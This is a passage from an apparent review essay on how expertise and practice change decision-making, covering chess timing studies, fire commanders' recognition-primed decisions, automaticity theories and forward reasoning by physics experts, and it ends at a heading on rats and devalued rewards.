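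Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, applied the same idea to more than 12 million games. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose one move after a very shallow search and another after a deep one. They defined the benefit of thinking as how much the second move improves the chance of winning over the first, as estimated by the deep search. In one of their examples, the shallow search picks a move that takes a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that the opponent can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so the benefit is large. When both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

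Players took longer over moves where thinking was more beneficial. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Thinking time tracked benefit more closely in stronger players at every time limit, although Russek and colleagues describe the increase with skill as modest. The shallow search might resemble the first impressions of strong players more than those of weak ones, so they also tried replacing it with a program trained to imitate lower-rated players, and the pattern remained.

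Stronger players do not seem to think less in general, but they are somewhat better at spending their time on positions where a first impression is likely to mislead them. They must therefore have some sense of which positions these are before they think them through. Russek and colleagues found a clue to this. People also thought longer when the first move that came to mind was right but they could not have been sure of it, even though the thinking changed nothing. Their thinking time matched the benefit they could have expected, given their uncertainty, more closely than it matched the actual benefit. Stored patterns may well provide the sense that a position is uncertain, but we cannot tell from the timing of moves whether they do, or what players did with the extra seconds.

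## How do experienced commanders decide without comparing options?

In 1985, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire, about their decisions (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, 1988). Textbook theories described decision-making as listing the options, scoring each on several criteria and choosing the one with the highest total. The researchers doubted that anyone could do this at a fire, and expected commanders to compare just two options at a time. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it was too cautious, because commanders usually considered only one option.

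### Coding 156 decision points

The 26 officers averaged 23 years' experience, and all had at least 12. They described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, that had been unusual or hard to command. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back through it, asking what the officer knew at each point, what the aim was and what other actions were possible.

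Klein and colleagues counted a moment as a decision point if they could identify at least two possible actions. The officers seldom saw these moments as decisions and usually could not name an alternative. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an answer themselves. The table shows how officers arrived at their actions. A fire at an oil pumping station has its own column because it burned for a week and the local officers had never seen anything like it.

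| How the officer arrived at the action | Other incidents | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 114 | 10 |
| Remembered one particular incident | 3 | 0 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 4 |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 134 | 22 |

Officers compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points, or just under 12% (the discussion in the same work gives 16). They usually compared them on a single consideration. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He chose a hand ladder over what was left of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

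Officers drew on particular past fires only three times, less often than the researchers had expected. In one case an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Klein and colleagues suggest that after hundreds of house fires, the individual cases merge in memory into a general type.

### From recognition to action

The researchers built their recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) explains that a commander who recognises a type of situation gets four things at once: the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen next, reasonable goals and a typical action. At a plastics factory, for example, an officer had his crew aim their hoses at the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within a minute if the water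 was reaching the heart of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

In the simplest variant of the model, which Klein thinks is probably the most common, the commander carries out the typical action without further thought. In one of the two harder variants, the commander is unsure what is going on, perhaps because an expectation has failed. Klein found that people then try to build a story that explains the evidence, and that if they have two competing stories, they judge which is more plausible. So commanders may compare explanations even when they don't compare actions.

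Sometimes a commander has no time to find an explanation. One officer sprayed what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house became very hot and very quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he reacted because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they do in a typical fire.

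In the other harder variant, the commander understands the situation but imagines carrying out the action before ordering it. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a road sign while two of his crew held on to her. He first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. But she was face down, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and the crew. A standard rescue strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't find another way to use it that was simple enough. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can go on from behind. This took less than a minute, and he never weighed one option against another.

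When he checked the plan, he overlooked that ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. The woman slipped out of hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope. People who stop at the first workable idea don't find out whether there was a better one.

Imagining a rescue step by step is deliberation, because the commander works out the consequences at the time of the decision. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) also describes the model as combining an automatic process that suggests an action with a deliberate one that tests it. The finding that commanders rarely compare options therefore doesn't show that they rarely deliberate. Klein and colleagues call the imagined check common but don't report how often it happened, though they also say that most recognised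 situations triggered an action immediately. Officers estimated that they took under a minute to decide at 78% of the decision points. But these estimates leave out the time they spent sizing up the situation, which the researchers came to see as often the most important part of the decision.

### Goals that come with the situation

Commanders also get their goals from recognizing the situation. In an apartment building, an officer found flames spreading up a laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor to stop them from above. When he learned that the fire had passed the third floor and saw smoke at the front of the building, his main goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out. He called for more crews and had them keep the front stairway clear, though the stairway had hardly mattered to him until then.

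This saves time, but a commander who misreads the situation will pursue the wrong goal. Imagining how an action will play out may not reveal the mistake, because the commander is checking whether the action will work, not whether the goal is right. Klein and colleagues mention a similar weakness in commanders, who tend to keep fighting a fire after they should have given it up. When a restaurant fire threatened a downtown high-rise, one commander abandoned the burning building and tried to stop the fire at the surrounding alleys. A subordinate sharply disagreed and wanted to keep fighting the original fire.

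Putting out a fire is normally a means of saving lives and property, so the subordinate may have been acting on a cached instrumental value that no longer applied. But the officer in charge gave up on putting out the fire, and we can't tell from one anecdote whether experience makes people more or less likely to persist.

### Weaknesses of the interviews

The interviews relied on memory, and eleven of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. An officer may have forgotten an option that he considered for only a second. Klein and colleagues tried not to lead the officers towards their own conclusion. They asked first about comparisons between options, and turned to other explanations only when they found none. However, they did not formally measure whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way, and they wrote that they were not offering the data as "firm evidence"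 for the model. Klein later wrote that the commanders reported no comparisons "at all", which overstates the original result.

The 12% figure also depends on counting decision points where the only alternative was foolish. If half the 156 points were like this, and officers never compared options at them, officers would have compared options at 18 of the remaining 78 points, or 23%, which is still a minority.

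Because all the officers were experienced, the study cannot show that people rely more on recognition as they gain experience. The pumping-station fire allows a rough comparison, because even experienced officers were almost novices there. Officers compared options at 36% of the decision points in that fire, against 7% in the other incidents. They finally brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and saw immediately what to do. This fits the model, but the officers also had days to decide and nearly always compared options in groups. Klein expects people to compare options when they have plenty of time or need to settle a disagreement, as well as when they are inexperienced.

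Finally, the researchers did not assess whether the decisions were correct, so their model of how experts decide offers only weak support for deciding that way.

### Scoring the first idea in chess

In chess, researchers can score a player's first idea. Klein reports a 1995 experiment in which he and three colleagues asked 16 skilled players to think aloud about four positions each, and noted the first move each player mentioned for each position. Grandmasters had given points to only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%), but 41 of the 64 first moves (64%) were among them. The first ideas were much better than random moves, though more than a third earned no points. Beating random moves is a low standard, because most legal moves are poor and even a casual player can avoid many of them.

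A harder test is whether players' first ideas are better than their later ones. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested the Take-the-First rule, that experts think of their best options first and so do well to list only a few and pick the first. They showed four positions to 34 players. Each player had 15 seconds to choose a move, another 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four minutes to settle on a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, rated the moves from 1 to 5.

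Only the ten masters, all rated 2400 or above, had first moves that were reliably better than their second and third. The moves they chose after 15 seconds were also as good as those they chose after the extra four minutes, while weaker players improved with time. The masters had room to improve, since their moves averaged 3.75 out of 5. But ten people and four positions are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the evidence that masters gain less from time than others fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Grandmasters in the Monaco tournaments made fewer blunders when they had more time, so we can't conclude that masters gain nothing from thinking.

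In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same positions online to 92 players with an average rating below 2000. The players' first moves were slightly better than their later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.159). They kept their first move as their final choice in only 37% of cases. The average expert rating was 2.32 for moves chosen in 15 seconds and 2.93 for those chosen with more time, which suggests that deliberate choices were better, although the paper concludes that intuitive choices were no worse.

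Together, the two studies suggest that a player's first idea becomes more trustworthy with skill. They do not show that stronger players consider fewer options. Masters listed the most candidate moves in the 2022 study, though not reliably more than the others, and higher-rated players listed more in the 2026 study. "First" also means something different in these studies than in the 1995 experiment, because someone who has 15 seconds to write down a move may already have considered and rejected another.

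### When an intuition deserves trust

Klein had spent years studying successful experts, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment. When they tried to identify their disagreements, they found that they agreed about most things. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue reminds the expert of stored information that provides the answer. They conclude that such intuition can develop only under two conditions.

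The first is a regular environment, in which cues reliably indicate what is happening or what an action will lead to. A building gives signs before it collapses, for example, and experienced nurses can detect an infection in a newborn before a blood test shows it. By contrast, public information doesn't reliably predict a share's future price, because if it did, the present price would already reflect it.

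The second condition is a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Misleading feedback can make things worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between.

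These conditions apply to particular tasks, and one person can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. A firefighter may know house fires thoroughly but have no experience of a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a task meets the conditions. Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting an unpredictable environment largely because a long study found that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers. If we judge an environment's predictability by whether experts succeed in it, we cannot then use that judgment to predict whether they will.

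Confidence is a poor substitute for checking the conditions, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. People tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

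Experts are better at noticing when something is unusual, as the officer did in the hot, quiet house. But they notice a change only if it disturbs a pattern they know. At the plastics factory, the officer ordered his men off the roof because it felt spongy, a feeling he had learned to recognise by walking on many roofs. If builders switched to a material that stays firm until it gives way, he would step onto the new roofs just as confidently.

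## What changes when a skill becomes automatic?

A fire officer's sense for roofs takes decades to form, so psychologists study how recognition replaces reasoning by using small tasks that people can repeat thousands of times in a few weeks. They call a performance automatic when it is fast, needs little attention and is hard to stop once triggered.

In 1967 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into three stages. At first the learner has to work out what to do. Then the parts of the skill begin to link up and errors become rarer. Finally the skill runs almost by itself, so a driver who once recited the steps of a gear change can now change gear while talking. These stages describe the change well but don't explain what the driver has stored, which later theories explain in different ways.

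### Letters that attract attention

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, showed participants up to four target characters before each trial. Twenty displays then flashed past, each containing up to four characters, and participants reported whether a target had appeared. In the consistent version of the task, a character that was ever a target never appeared as a distractor. In the varied version, a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on another.

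In the varied version, people did much worse when they had more characters to look for or look at. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people were comparing the characters one by one, and called this controlled search. In the consistent version, after practice, people did almost equally well however many characters there were. Shiffrin and Schneider called this automatic detection. On their account, consistent practice teaches people to attend to the targets, so that a target draws attention as soon as it appears.

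Shiffrin and Schneider tested this with four new participants, who searched for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they found rose from just over 50% to about 90%. At first they kept rehearsing the letters they were looking for, but after about 600 trials they only glanced at them. After 2,100 trials, Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the targets and distractors and told the participants. Performance fell well below its level at the start of training. The participants then needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90%, compared with about 900 the first time.

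Another group had already practiced for some 20,000 trials, searching for digits among consonants or consonants among digits. They found both of two targets about 80% of the time before the swap and about 20% afterwards, and they hardly improved over nearly 1,600 trials. They had all predicted that the swap would make no difference. They could tell digits from letters, so confusion between the two sets does not explain the result. The same people also did the varied version, where changing from letters to digits or back had almost no effect.

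Shiffrin and Schneider propose that the old targets kept drawing attention after they had become distractors. A further experiment supported this explanation. When a former target appeared in a place people were supposed to ignore, they often missed a real target shown elsewhere at the same moment.

The participants knew what the new targets were and wanted to find them, but the link between seeing a letter and shifting attention persisted. The experiment therefore can't show whether practice makes people keep pursuing an outcome that has lost its value.

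### Steps that merge into one rule

In ACT, the psychologist John Anderson's general theory of thinking, practice builds rules. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) identifies the theory's central unit as the production rule, which specifies what to do under certain conditions. Suppose forms for more than $100 need a stamp. A new clerk recalls the limit, finds the amount on the form, compares the two and then decides whether to stamp it. With practice, these steps merge into a single rule: if the amount is over $100, stamp the form.

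Merging steps saves a lot of time at first and less later. Suppose each run through a procedure removes a quarter of the remaining steps. A procedure of 16 steps shrinks to 12, then 9, then about 7, so the savings are four steps, then three, then two. This matches what researchers find in nearly every skill, from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems, where people speed up quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

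A merged rule, unlike a memory of particular forms, also works for amounts the clerk has never seen. Researchers can therefore give people new cases to test which one they have acquired.

### A race between memory and method

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) proposed that a skill can become automatic without any improvement in the person's method. Each time people deal with a problem, they store a separate memory of it, including their goal and response. When the problem comes up again, they try to recall an answer while also applying the original method, and use whichever answer arrives first. An adult who recalls a sum from memory can still work it out by counting.

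In one of Logan's experiments, people judged whether four-letter strings were English words. They became much faster at strings they had already seen, but only slightly faster at new ones. A better general method would have helped about equally with both.

The race can be worked through with numbers. Suppose that a method always takes 3 seconds, while recalling one stored solution takes 4 seconds on average, sometimes more and sometimes less. Logan modelled such times with the Weibull distribution, a family of curves with an adjustable shape. If the shape parameter is 2, the chance that a single retrieval takes longer than *t* seconds is

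chance = exp(−(t ÷ a)²)

where *a* is about 4.51 if the average is to be 4 seconds. The fastest of *n* solutions takes longer than *t* only if all *n* of them do, so we multiply the chance by itself *n* times:

chance = exp(−n × (t ÷ a)²) = exp(−(t ÷ (a ÷ √n))²)

This is the original curve with *a* divided by √n. If each encounter adds one solution to the race, the fastest solution therefore takes 4 ÷ √n seconds on average, or 0.4 seconds after 100 encounters.

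| Stored solutions | Fastest solution, on average | Method finishes first | Time to answer, on average | Answer ready within 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | always | 3.0 s | 0% |
| 1 | 4.0 s | 64% | 2.6 s | 5% |
| 4 | 2.0 s | 17% | 1.9 s | 18% |
| 10 | 1.3 s | 1% | 1.3 s | 39% |
| 25 | 0.8 s | under 0.01% | 0.8 s | 71% |
| 100 | 0.4 s | practically never | 0.4 s | 99% |

The method takes 3 seconds in every row. A person still has it and will need it for unfamiliar problems, but on familiar ones it seldom finishes first. How soon that happens depends on how fast the method is. In Logan's own simulations, where the method was about as quick as a single retrieval and its speed varied, it still won 16% of races after 32 encounters.

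The same model explains why improvement slows down. Halving the retrieval time takes four times as many encounters, so going from 100 to 400 saves only another 0.2 seconds.

People may not run the two processes side by side. Logan also gave people problems such as "is A + 5 = F?", which beginners solve by counting through the alphabet. After seeing each of the hardest problems about 24 times, people suddenly began to improve faster on them. A race between the two processes would not produce this sudden change. Many people said they had deliberately memorised those answers.

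The psychologist Rickard found a similar break with other invented arithmetic problems. People had switched completely to memory by about the 60th encounter with each problem. Their times followed the usual smooth curve while they calculated and again while they remembered, but not across the switch. Rickard took this as evidence against Logan's theory and proposed one based on limits of attention. If people can run only one process at a time, they would not get the early saving in the table, where one stored solution brings the average to 2.6 seconds, less than either process takes alone. Rickard's results still support the larger claim that stored answers replace the method.

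Memory may also explain part of how practice changes performance in search tasks. In *A comparison of process and memory-based theories of automaticity*, people memorised a list and then judged whether an item belonged to it, with a distracting task in between to stop them rehearsing. With consistent practice, the effects of the distraction and the length of the list shrank together, as we would expect if people stopped searching the list and began to recall the answer for each item. Logan accepts that people also learn to attend to targets, but suspects that this matters mainly when they must pick something out of a crowded display.

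### Rules that work in one direction

Whether a skill is stored as rules or as remembered answers should affect how well someone can use it backwards. If you remember that 7 × 8 = 56, you can use the same memory to find what to multiply by 7 to get 56, but a production rule works only from its condition to its action.

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, used this difference to look for both. Students memorised eight facts, for example that people had gone skydiving at 5 p.m. on a Saturday and 4 p.m. the following Monday. They then learned that each fact illustrated a rule. For skydiving, the second session was always two days later and one hour earlier than the first. From then on, they were given one session and had to work out the other, practising each sport's rule mainly in one direction, either forwards or backwards.

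On the first day, direction made little difference. In the second experiment, which lasted five days, students were faster in the practised direction than in reverse from about the third day, after some 64 trials. On the last day, they were about 0.6 seconds slower in reverse on rules they had begun to reverse only that day or the day before. On rules they had been reversing for longer, the difference was 0.04 seconds. Answers took around 6.5 seconds, so even the larger difference was modest.

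The students also stored particular answers. They solved repeated problems about half a second faster than new ones. In a third experiment, Anderson and colleagues had some students practise each rule on just two problems. On new problems, this group then took 11.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for students who had practised on varied problems.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that learners start by comparing a new problem with a memorised example, then state the rule to themselves, and later use both remembered answers and rules that work in only one direction. These stages overlap. The evidence that one-way rules and remembered answers are separate is somewhat mixed. Remembered answers should work equally well in both directions, but in the second experiment, reversing the direction slowed students about as much on repeated problems as on new ones. The third experiment found the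 expected difference, but only in errors.

By the end of the second experiment, the students could no longer recall 37% of the original examples, but their error rate on the task was only 3%. People can keep using a rule after they forget the examples they learned it from.

### What skilled golfers forget

Skilled people may also forget what they have just done. In golf studies published in 2001, the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked experienced golfers and novices how to putt in general, and then what they remembered of the putt they had just made. The experienced golfers knew more than the novices about putting in general but remembered less about their own putt. They remembered more when they used an oddly shaped and weighted putter.

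Beilock and Carr took this to mean that skilled golfers no longer attend to each step of a putt, and so have little to remember. Logan's theory allows another explanation. A golfer may store every putt but have trouble recalling one among thousands of similar ones, in which case a putt with a strange club would be easier to recall. Beilock and Carr's later work with Sarah Wierenga favours the first explanation. Experienced golfers putted as well as usual while listening for a certain word, but novices putted worse. With the strange putter, the experienced golfers also putted worse while listening, which suggests that the unfamiliar club made them attend to the stroke again.

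### What automaticity frees

People often say that automatic skills free attention for higher-level choices. The psychologists LaBerge and Samuels, for example, argued in 1974 that children may be unable to read for meaning until they recognise letters and words automatically. Similarly, a golfer who doesn't have to think about her arms can attend to the slope of the green.

Logan is more cautious. He points out that experimenters usually choose a second task that interferes with the beginner's method, so the interference should shrink when people stop using that method. Someone who counts through the alphabet will struggle to repeat a list of letters at the same time. Once they remember the answers, the list may not bother them, but a task that disrupts recall might. Practice frees whatever the old method needed, but the new method may still need attention.

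All these accounts predict that practice raises the share of decisions people make without deliberation on problems they have met before (measure (a) in the first section) and improves their performance under time pressure (measure (c)). But the two need not rise together. In the table above, someone with ten stored solutions uses the method to work out an answer only 1% of the time, yet has an answer ready within a second only 39% of the time, and so would still do badly under a one-second limit.

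The opposite can also happen, because people don't have to accept the first answer that comes to mind. Logan notes that skilled typists can stop within about one keystroke of a signal to stop, and argues that people remain in control of what they do automatically. A clerk with 100 stored solutions could still wait for the method to finish whenever a mistake would be serious, and so score high on (c) but low on (a).

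The theories also differ on what should happen when a person's goal changes. Logan's records include the goal, and people retrieve them when they meet the same problem with the same goal again. Anderson's rules can also include a goal among their conditions. When the goal changes, people should therefore not use many of these records and rules. But in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments, the old targets drew participants' attention even when they were looking for something else.

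Finally, people who execute a skill automatically can deliberate more about other things. The learners in van Opheusden's four-in-a-row game came to overlook fewer features and plan further ahead. A golfer who no longer thinks about her stroke may spend longer choosing her line, so we would need to record both to judge how much she deliberates. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued, however, that the best performers keep parts of their skill from becoming automatic.

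## Do experts stop working backwards from the goal?

Someone who has stored the steps of a skill may no longer need to think about what they are for. Psychologists have studied this mainly in physics, where students often start from the quantity they need to find, while experienced physicists seem to start from the quantities they are given.

Starting from the goal is the core of means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972. The solver looks for the biggest difference between the present state and the goal, and then for an action that would remove it. If something blocks that action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. Anderson repeats their example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car would remove, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent must telephone the shop.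 The phone call has only instrumental value, and the parent can trace it back through each step to the goal of getting the child to school.

### One slope, two directions

Suppose a block slides from rest down a frictionless slope 10 metres long, at 30 degrees to the horizontal. Gravity accelerates falling objects at *g* = 10 m/s². How fast is the block moving at the bottom?

A novice starts from the unknown speed *v* and works back:

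1. For an object starting from rest, *v*² = 2 × acceleration × distance. The distance is 10 metres, so the novice needs the acceleration.
2. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the novice needs the force.
3. The part of gravity that pulls along the slope is mass × *g* × sin 30°, or 5 newtons for each kilogram.

The novice then goes back up the chain. The acceleration is 5 m/s², so *v*² = 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, and *v* = 10 m/s.

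An expert sees a problem about energy. The block drops 10 × sin 30° = 5 metres, and without friction, all the energy it loses by dropping becomes energy of motion. So ½ × mass × *v*² = mass × *g* × 5, which again gives *v*² = 100 and *v* = 10 m/s. This is forward reasoning, in which the expert starts from the given facts and works out what follows.

The expert differs from the novice both in direction and in choice of principle, and either difference could occur without the other:

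| | Backwards from the speed | Forwards from the given facts |
|---|---|---|
| Using forces | Speed requires acceleration, which requires force | The angle gives the force, then the acceleration, then the speed |
| Using energy | Speed requires the drop, which requires length and angle | Length and angle give the drop, then the speed |

The finished calculation may look the same in both columns, so researchers ask people to think aloud and note the order in which they mention the equations.

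### One expert and one novice

Simon and Simon (1978), in *Individual differences in solving physics problems*, analysed what one expert and one novice said as they thought aloud while solving simple problems of motion in a straight line. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, report that the expert was about four times as fast. He worked forwards, often stating a result without mentioning the formula behind it. The novice worked backwards, and typically stated each formula, rearranged it and put in the numbers.

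Simon and Simon reproduced both people's choices of equation with two small computer programs that contained basically the same equations. The expert program selected an equation when the problem supplied every quantity in it except one, while the novice program selected an equation because it contained the quantity to be found. So the two people could have differed in what prompted them to think of an equation, even if they knew the same ones.

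*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) extended these programs to problems about forces and energy. The models accounted well for the order in which people applied principles. The novice model chose an equation, matched its symbols to the problem and used it in separate steps, while the expert model did all three in one step. This fits what people say aloud. Hambrick (1998), summarizing a companion paper by the same team, notes that experts mention the quantity they have found but not the equation they used.

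Even the expert model used goals. At the start, it set a goal such as solving the problem using energy, which prevented rules belonging to other methods from interfering. It left out only the equation-by-equation search back from the unknown.

### How people come to work forwards

Jill Larkin also wrote a program, Able, that starts as a novice and becomes more expert with practice. Each time Able finds a quantity by working backwards, it stores a new rule that runs forwards. If it has used the starting speed, final speed and time to find an acceleration, the new rule is that whenever these three quantities are available, the acceleration is too. The next time, Able can apply the rule without first looking for a use for the acceleration.

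In the slope problem, Able would learn one rule for finding the force from the angle, another for finding acceleration from force, and a third for finding speed from acceleration. It could then use these rules to find the speed even if a new problem required only the force. Able shows how a person could first take a step to reach a goal and later take it without considering the goal. But it learns each rule from a single success, which Chi and colleagues consider unrealistic.

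The psychologist John Sweller argued in the 1980s that means-ends analysis is a poor way to learn, even when it produces the right answer. The solver must track the goal, the present state, the difference between them and any unfinished subgoals. This takes up much of working memory and leaves little attention for learning what kind of problem it is. The solver is therefore slow to acquire a schema, which is organised knowledge about a type of situation, including what usually works in it.

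On a frictionless slope, the length and angle affect the final speed only through the drop, so a 10-metre slope at 30 degrees and a 5-metre vertical fall both give 10 m/s. A student could solve both problems by working back from speed to acceleration to force and never notice why the answers agree. Sweller suggested removing the specific goal and asking learners to find as many quantities as they can, so that they have nothing to work back from.

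Some independent evidence supports the claim that subgoals are demanding. Anderson and a colleague studied the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The time people took over a move correlated strongly with the number of subgoals they had to set before it. This shows that subgoals take time, but not that they prevent learning.

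Working backwards may be enough to teach someone small forward steps while delaying the schema they need to choose which steps to take. This would explain why Able seems to contradict Sweller by learning its forward rules from working backwards. Able's rules only connect one quantity to another, and storing them requires no attention. It could acquire all three rules for the slope without ever representing the problem as one about energy.

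### Sorting problems by principle

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied how people see a problem before they solve it. They asked experts and novices to sort problems on index cards by how they would solve them. According to *How Experts Differ from Novices*, the novices grouped problems that contained the same objects. One described a pile as "Blocks on inclined planes with angles". The experts sorted by principle, and one labelled a pile "Conservation of energy".

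If an expert recognises the type of problem, the schema already contains a route to the answer, so the expert doesn't need to search backwards for one. But the goal may still affect which route the expert chooses. In our slope problem, the expert uses energy partly because the goal is to find a speed. If the goal were to find how long the slide takes, using forces would be more direct. The acceleration is 5 m/s², so the block takes 2 seconds to slide 10 metres. An expert can consider the goal once, while reading the question, and then calculate forwards without returning to it.

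The sorting task can't show whether this happens, because it asks people to classify problems, not solve them. Chi and colleagues believe that solvers form their picture of a problem mainly while reading it, and complete that picture within about 30 to 40 seconds. Solvers may say very little of this aloud.

### Doctors who reason from findings to disease

In 1986 Patel and Groen found a similar contrast in medicine. Seven cardiologists read about a patient with acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the inner lining of the heart. They had to make a diagnosis and explain the underlying disease process. The doctors who got the diagnosis right gave explanations that fit a model of pure forward reasoning, from the findings in the text through a chain of causes. Those who got it wrong tended to mix forward and backward reasoning. They started with a broad hypothesis and worked back to the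 findings, or brought in irrelevant rules.

All seven were specialists, so the result shows a difference between correct and incorrect diagnoses, not between experts and novices. The direction of their reasoning may also result from knowing the answer. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis can explain the case in order from symptoms to disease, while one who is unsure has to check whether a guess fits the symptoms.

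Working back from a hypothesis is also different from working back from a goal. The physics student knows which quantity to find and can look for what would lead to it, whereas the doctor's goal of finding out what is wrong doesn't suggest any particular disease to work back from. The cardiologists may have kept their goal in mind equally well whether they reasoned forwards or backwards, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts lose sight of their goals.

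### When experts work backwards

Experts still sometimes work backwards from the goal. Chi and colleagues cite Larkin's finding that experts switch from simple forward working to sophisticated means-ends analysis when problems get harder. Doctors may do something similar. The review *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* describes a view that doctors diagnose mostly by recognizing patterns and deliberately test hypotheses only in difficult cases.

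The problems Simon and Simon used came from a high-school textbook and were probably routine for the expert but not for the novice, so the difference in direction may reflect familiarity with the problems. An expert facing an unfamiliar problem might have worked backwards too. In 1992 the psychologists Priest and Lindsay questioned whether experts and novices work in different directions at all.

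Chi and colleagues had already found reasons for doubt when they gave five problems from a college textbook to two physics professors and two first-year students with top grades. The professors averaged about nine minutes on the problems they solved correctly. One student solved only one problem, but the other got four and a half right and averaged seven minutes. The experts might have been faster if the task had stressed speed. The number of equations people wrote did not differ systematically with skill either. When the students were stuck, they wrote down every related equation they could think of and looked for hints, rather than working backwards from the goal.

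In one of the textbook problems, a block slides down a slope at constant speed. Someone then launches it up the same slope, and the solver must find how far it goes before stopping. One expert, a professor, used means-ends analysis. He chose an equation that contained the unknown distance, noticed that it also contained the unknown acceleration *a*, and said, "We don't know a but that's not hard to find." He then worked out the forces to get it.

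One of the students started from the same equation and also went on to the acceleration. But he first attributed the acceleration to friction alone, and included gravity only when he drew the forces. The professor saw that both forces pull the block back on the way up, and that they are equal because they had balanced when the block slid down at constant speed. Both men worked in the same direction, but the professor did better because he understood the forces.

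On another problem, the same professor calculated a value he didn't need. Once he realised the problem was simpler than he had thought, he solved it in about 80 seconds. Forward reasoning generally carries the risk of unneeded calculations, because the given facts don't show which of their consequences the question requires.

### Can experts still say what a step is for?

An expert may leave the goal out of their working and still be able to say what each step is for. That understanding matters when the problem changes. Suppose the original slope is rough, with a coefficient of friction of 0.2. Friction reduces the acceleration from 5 to about 3.3 m/s², so the block reaches the bottom at about 8.1 m/s. Someone who has only learned to calculate the speed from the drop whenever there is a slope will still answer 10 m/s, while someone who knows that the drop matters because the lost height turns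 into speed can see that friction now takes some of that energy.

Some evidence suggests that experts keep this understanding. *How Experts Differ from Novices* reports that physics experts, when asked how they would approach a problem, usually named a principle and explained why it applied, while competent beginners usually described which equations they would use. The professor with the launched block also went back to the balance of forces in the first part to check his acceleration. Beilock and Carr's experienced golfers could still say more than novices about putting in general.

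Simon and Simon's expert made about one comment per problem on what he was doing, while the novice made five. These comments included plans, intentions, and remarks on errors and on the physical meaning of an equation. The difference doesn't show whether the expert could have explained a step if asked, because he may have just had less to say. Chi and colleagues suggest that he could recognise a correct solution, or check it by a second method, without voicing any doubts.

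Physics professors may also be unusually good at remembering the reasons for each step, because they explain those reasons to students every year. An engineer who has used the same formula for twenty years without teaching it might do worse. Regular practice in a subject doesn't make someone good at teaching it, though a person can explain a step badly and still understand its purpose.

These comparisons all involve different people, so they can't show whether any one person's understanding survives practice. Perhaps the students who understood the reasons best were the ones who became experts. For a better test, researchers could follow the same students until they solve frictionless-slope problems quickly and forwards, asking them at intervals why they use the drop. The researchers should then give them a problem with a rough slope without pointing out the change, because people who can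 give a reason when asked may not use it unprompted.

An older experiment on algebra shows how this can happen. Paige and Simon gave people word problems that described impossible situations. In one, a board is cut in two. The first piece is two-thirds as long as the whole board, and the second is four feet longer than the first. A few people saw at once that this was impossible. Others, who surely knew that boards have positive lengths, set up their equations first and realised only later that a board length of minus 12 feet made no sense.

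## Does practice make people keep pursuing a means that has stopped paying?

The studies of experts so far measured what people remember, how quickly they respond and how good their choices are. None tested whether people keep performing a well-practised action once it no longer serves its purpose. To find out whether practice also keeps the value of a means from changing, experimenters have to train people or animals to work for a reward and then make that reward worthless.

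### Rats that work for food they no longer want

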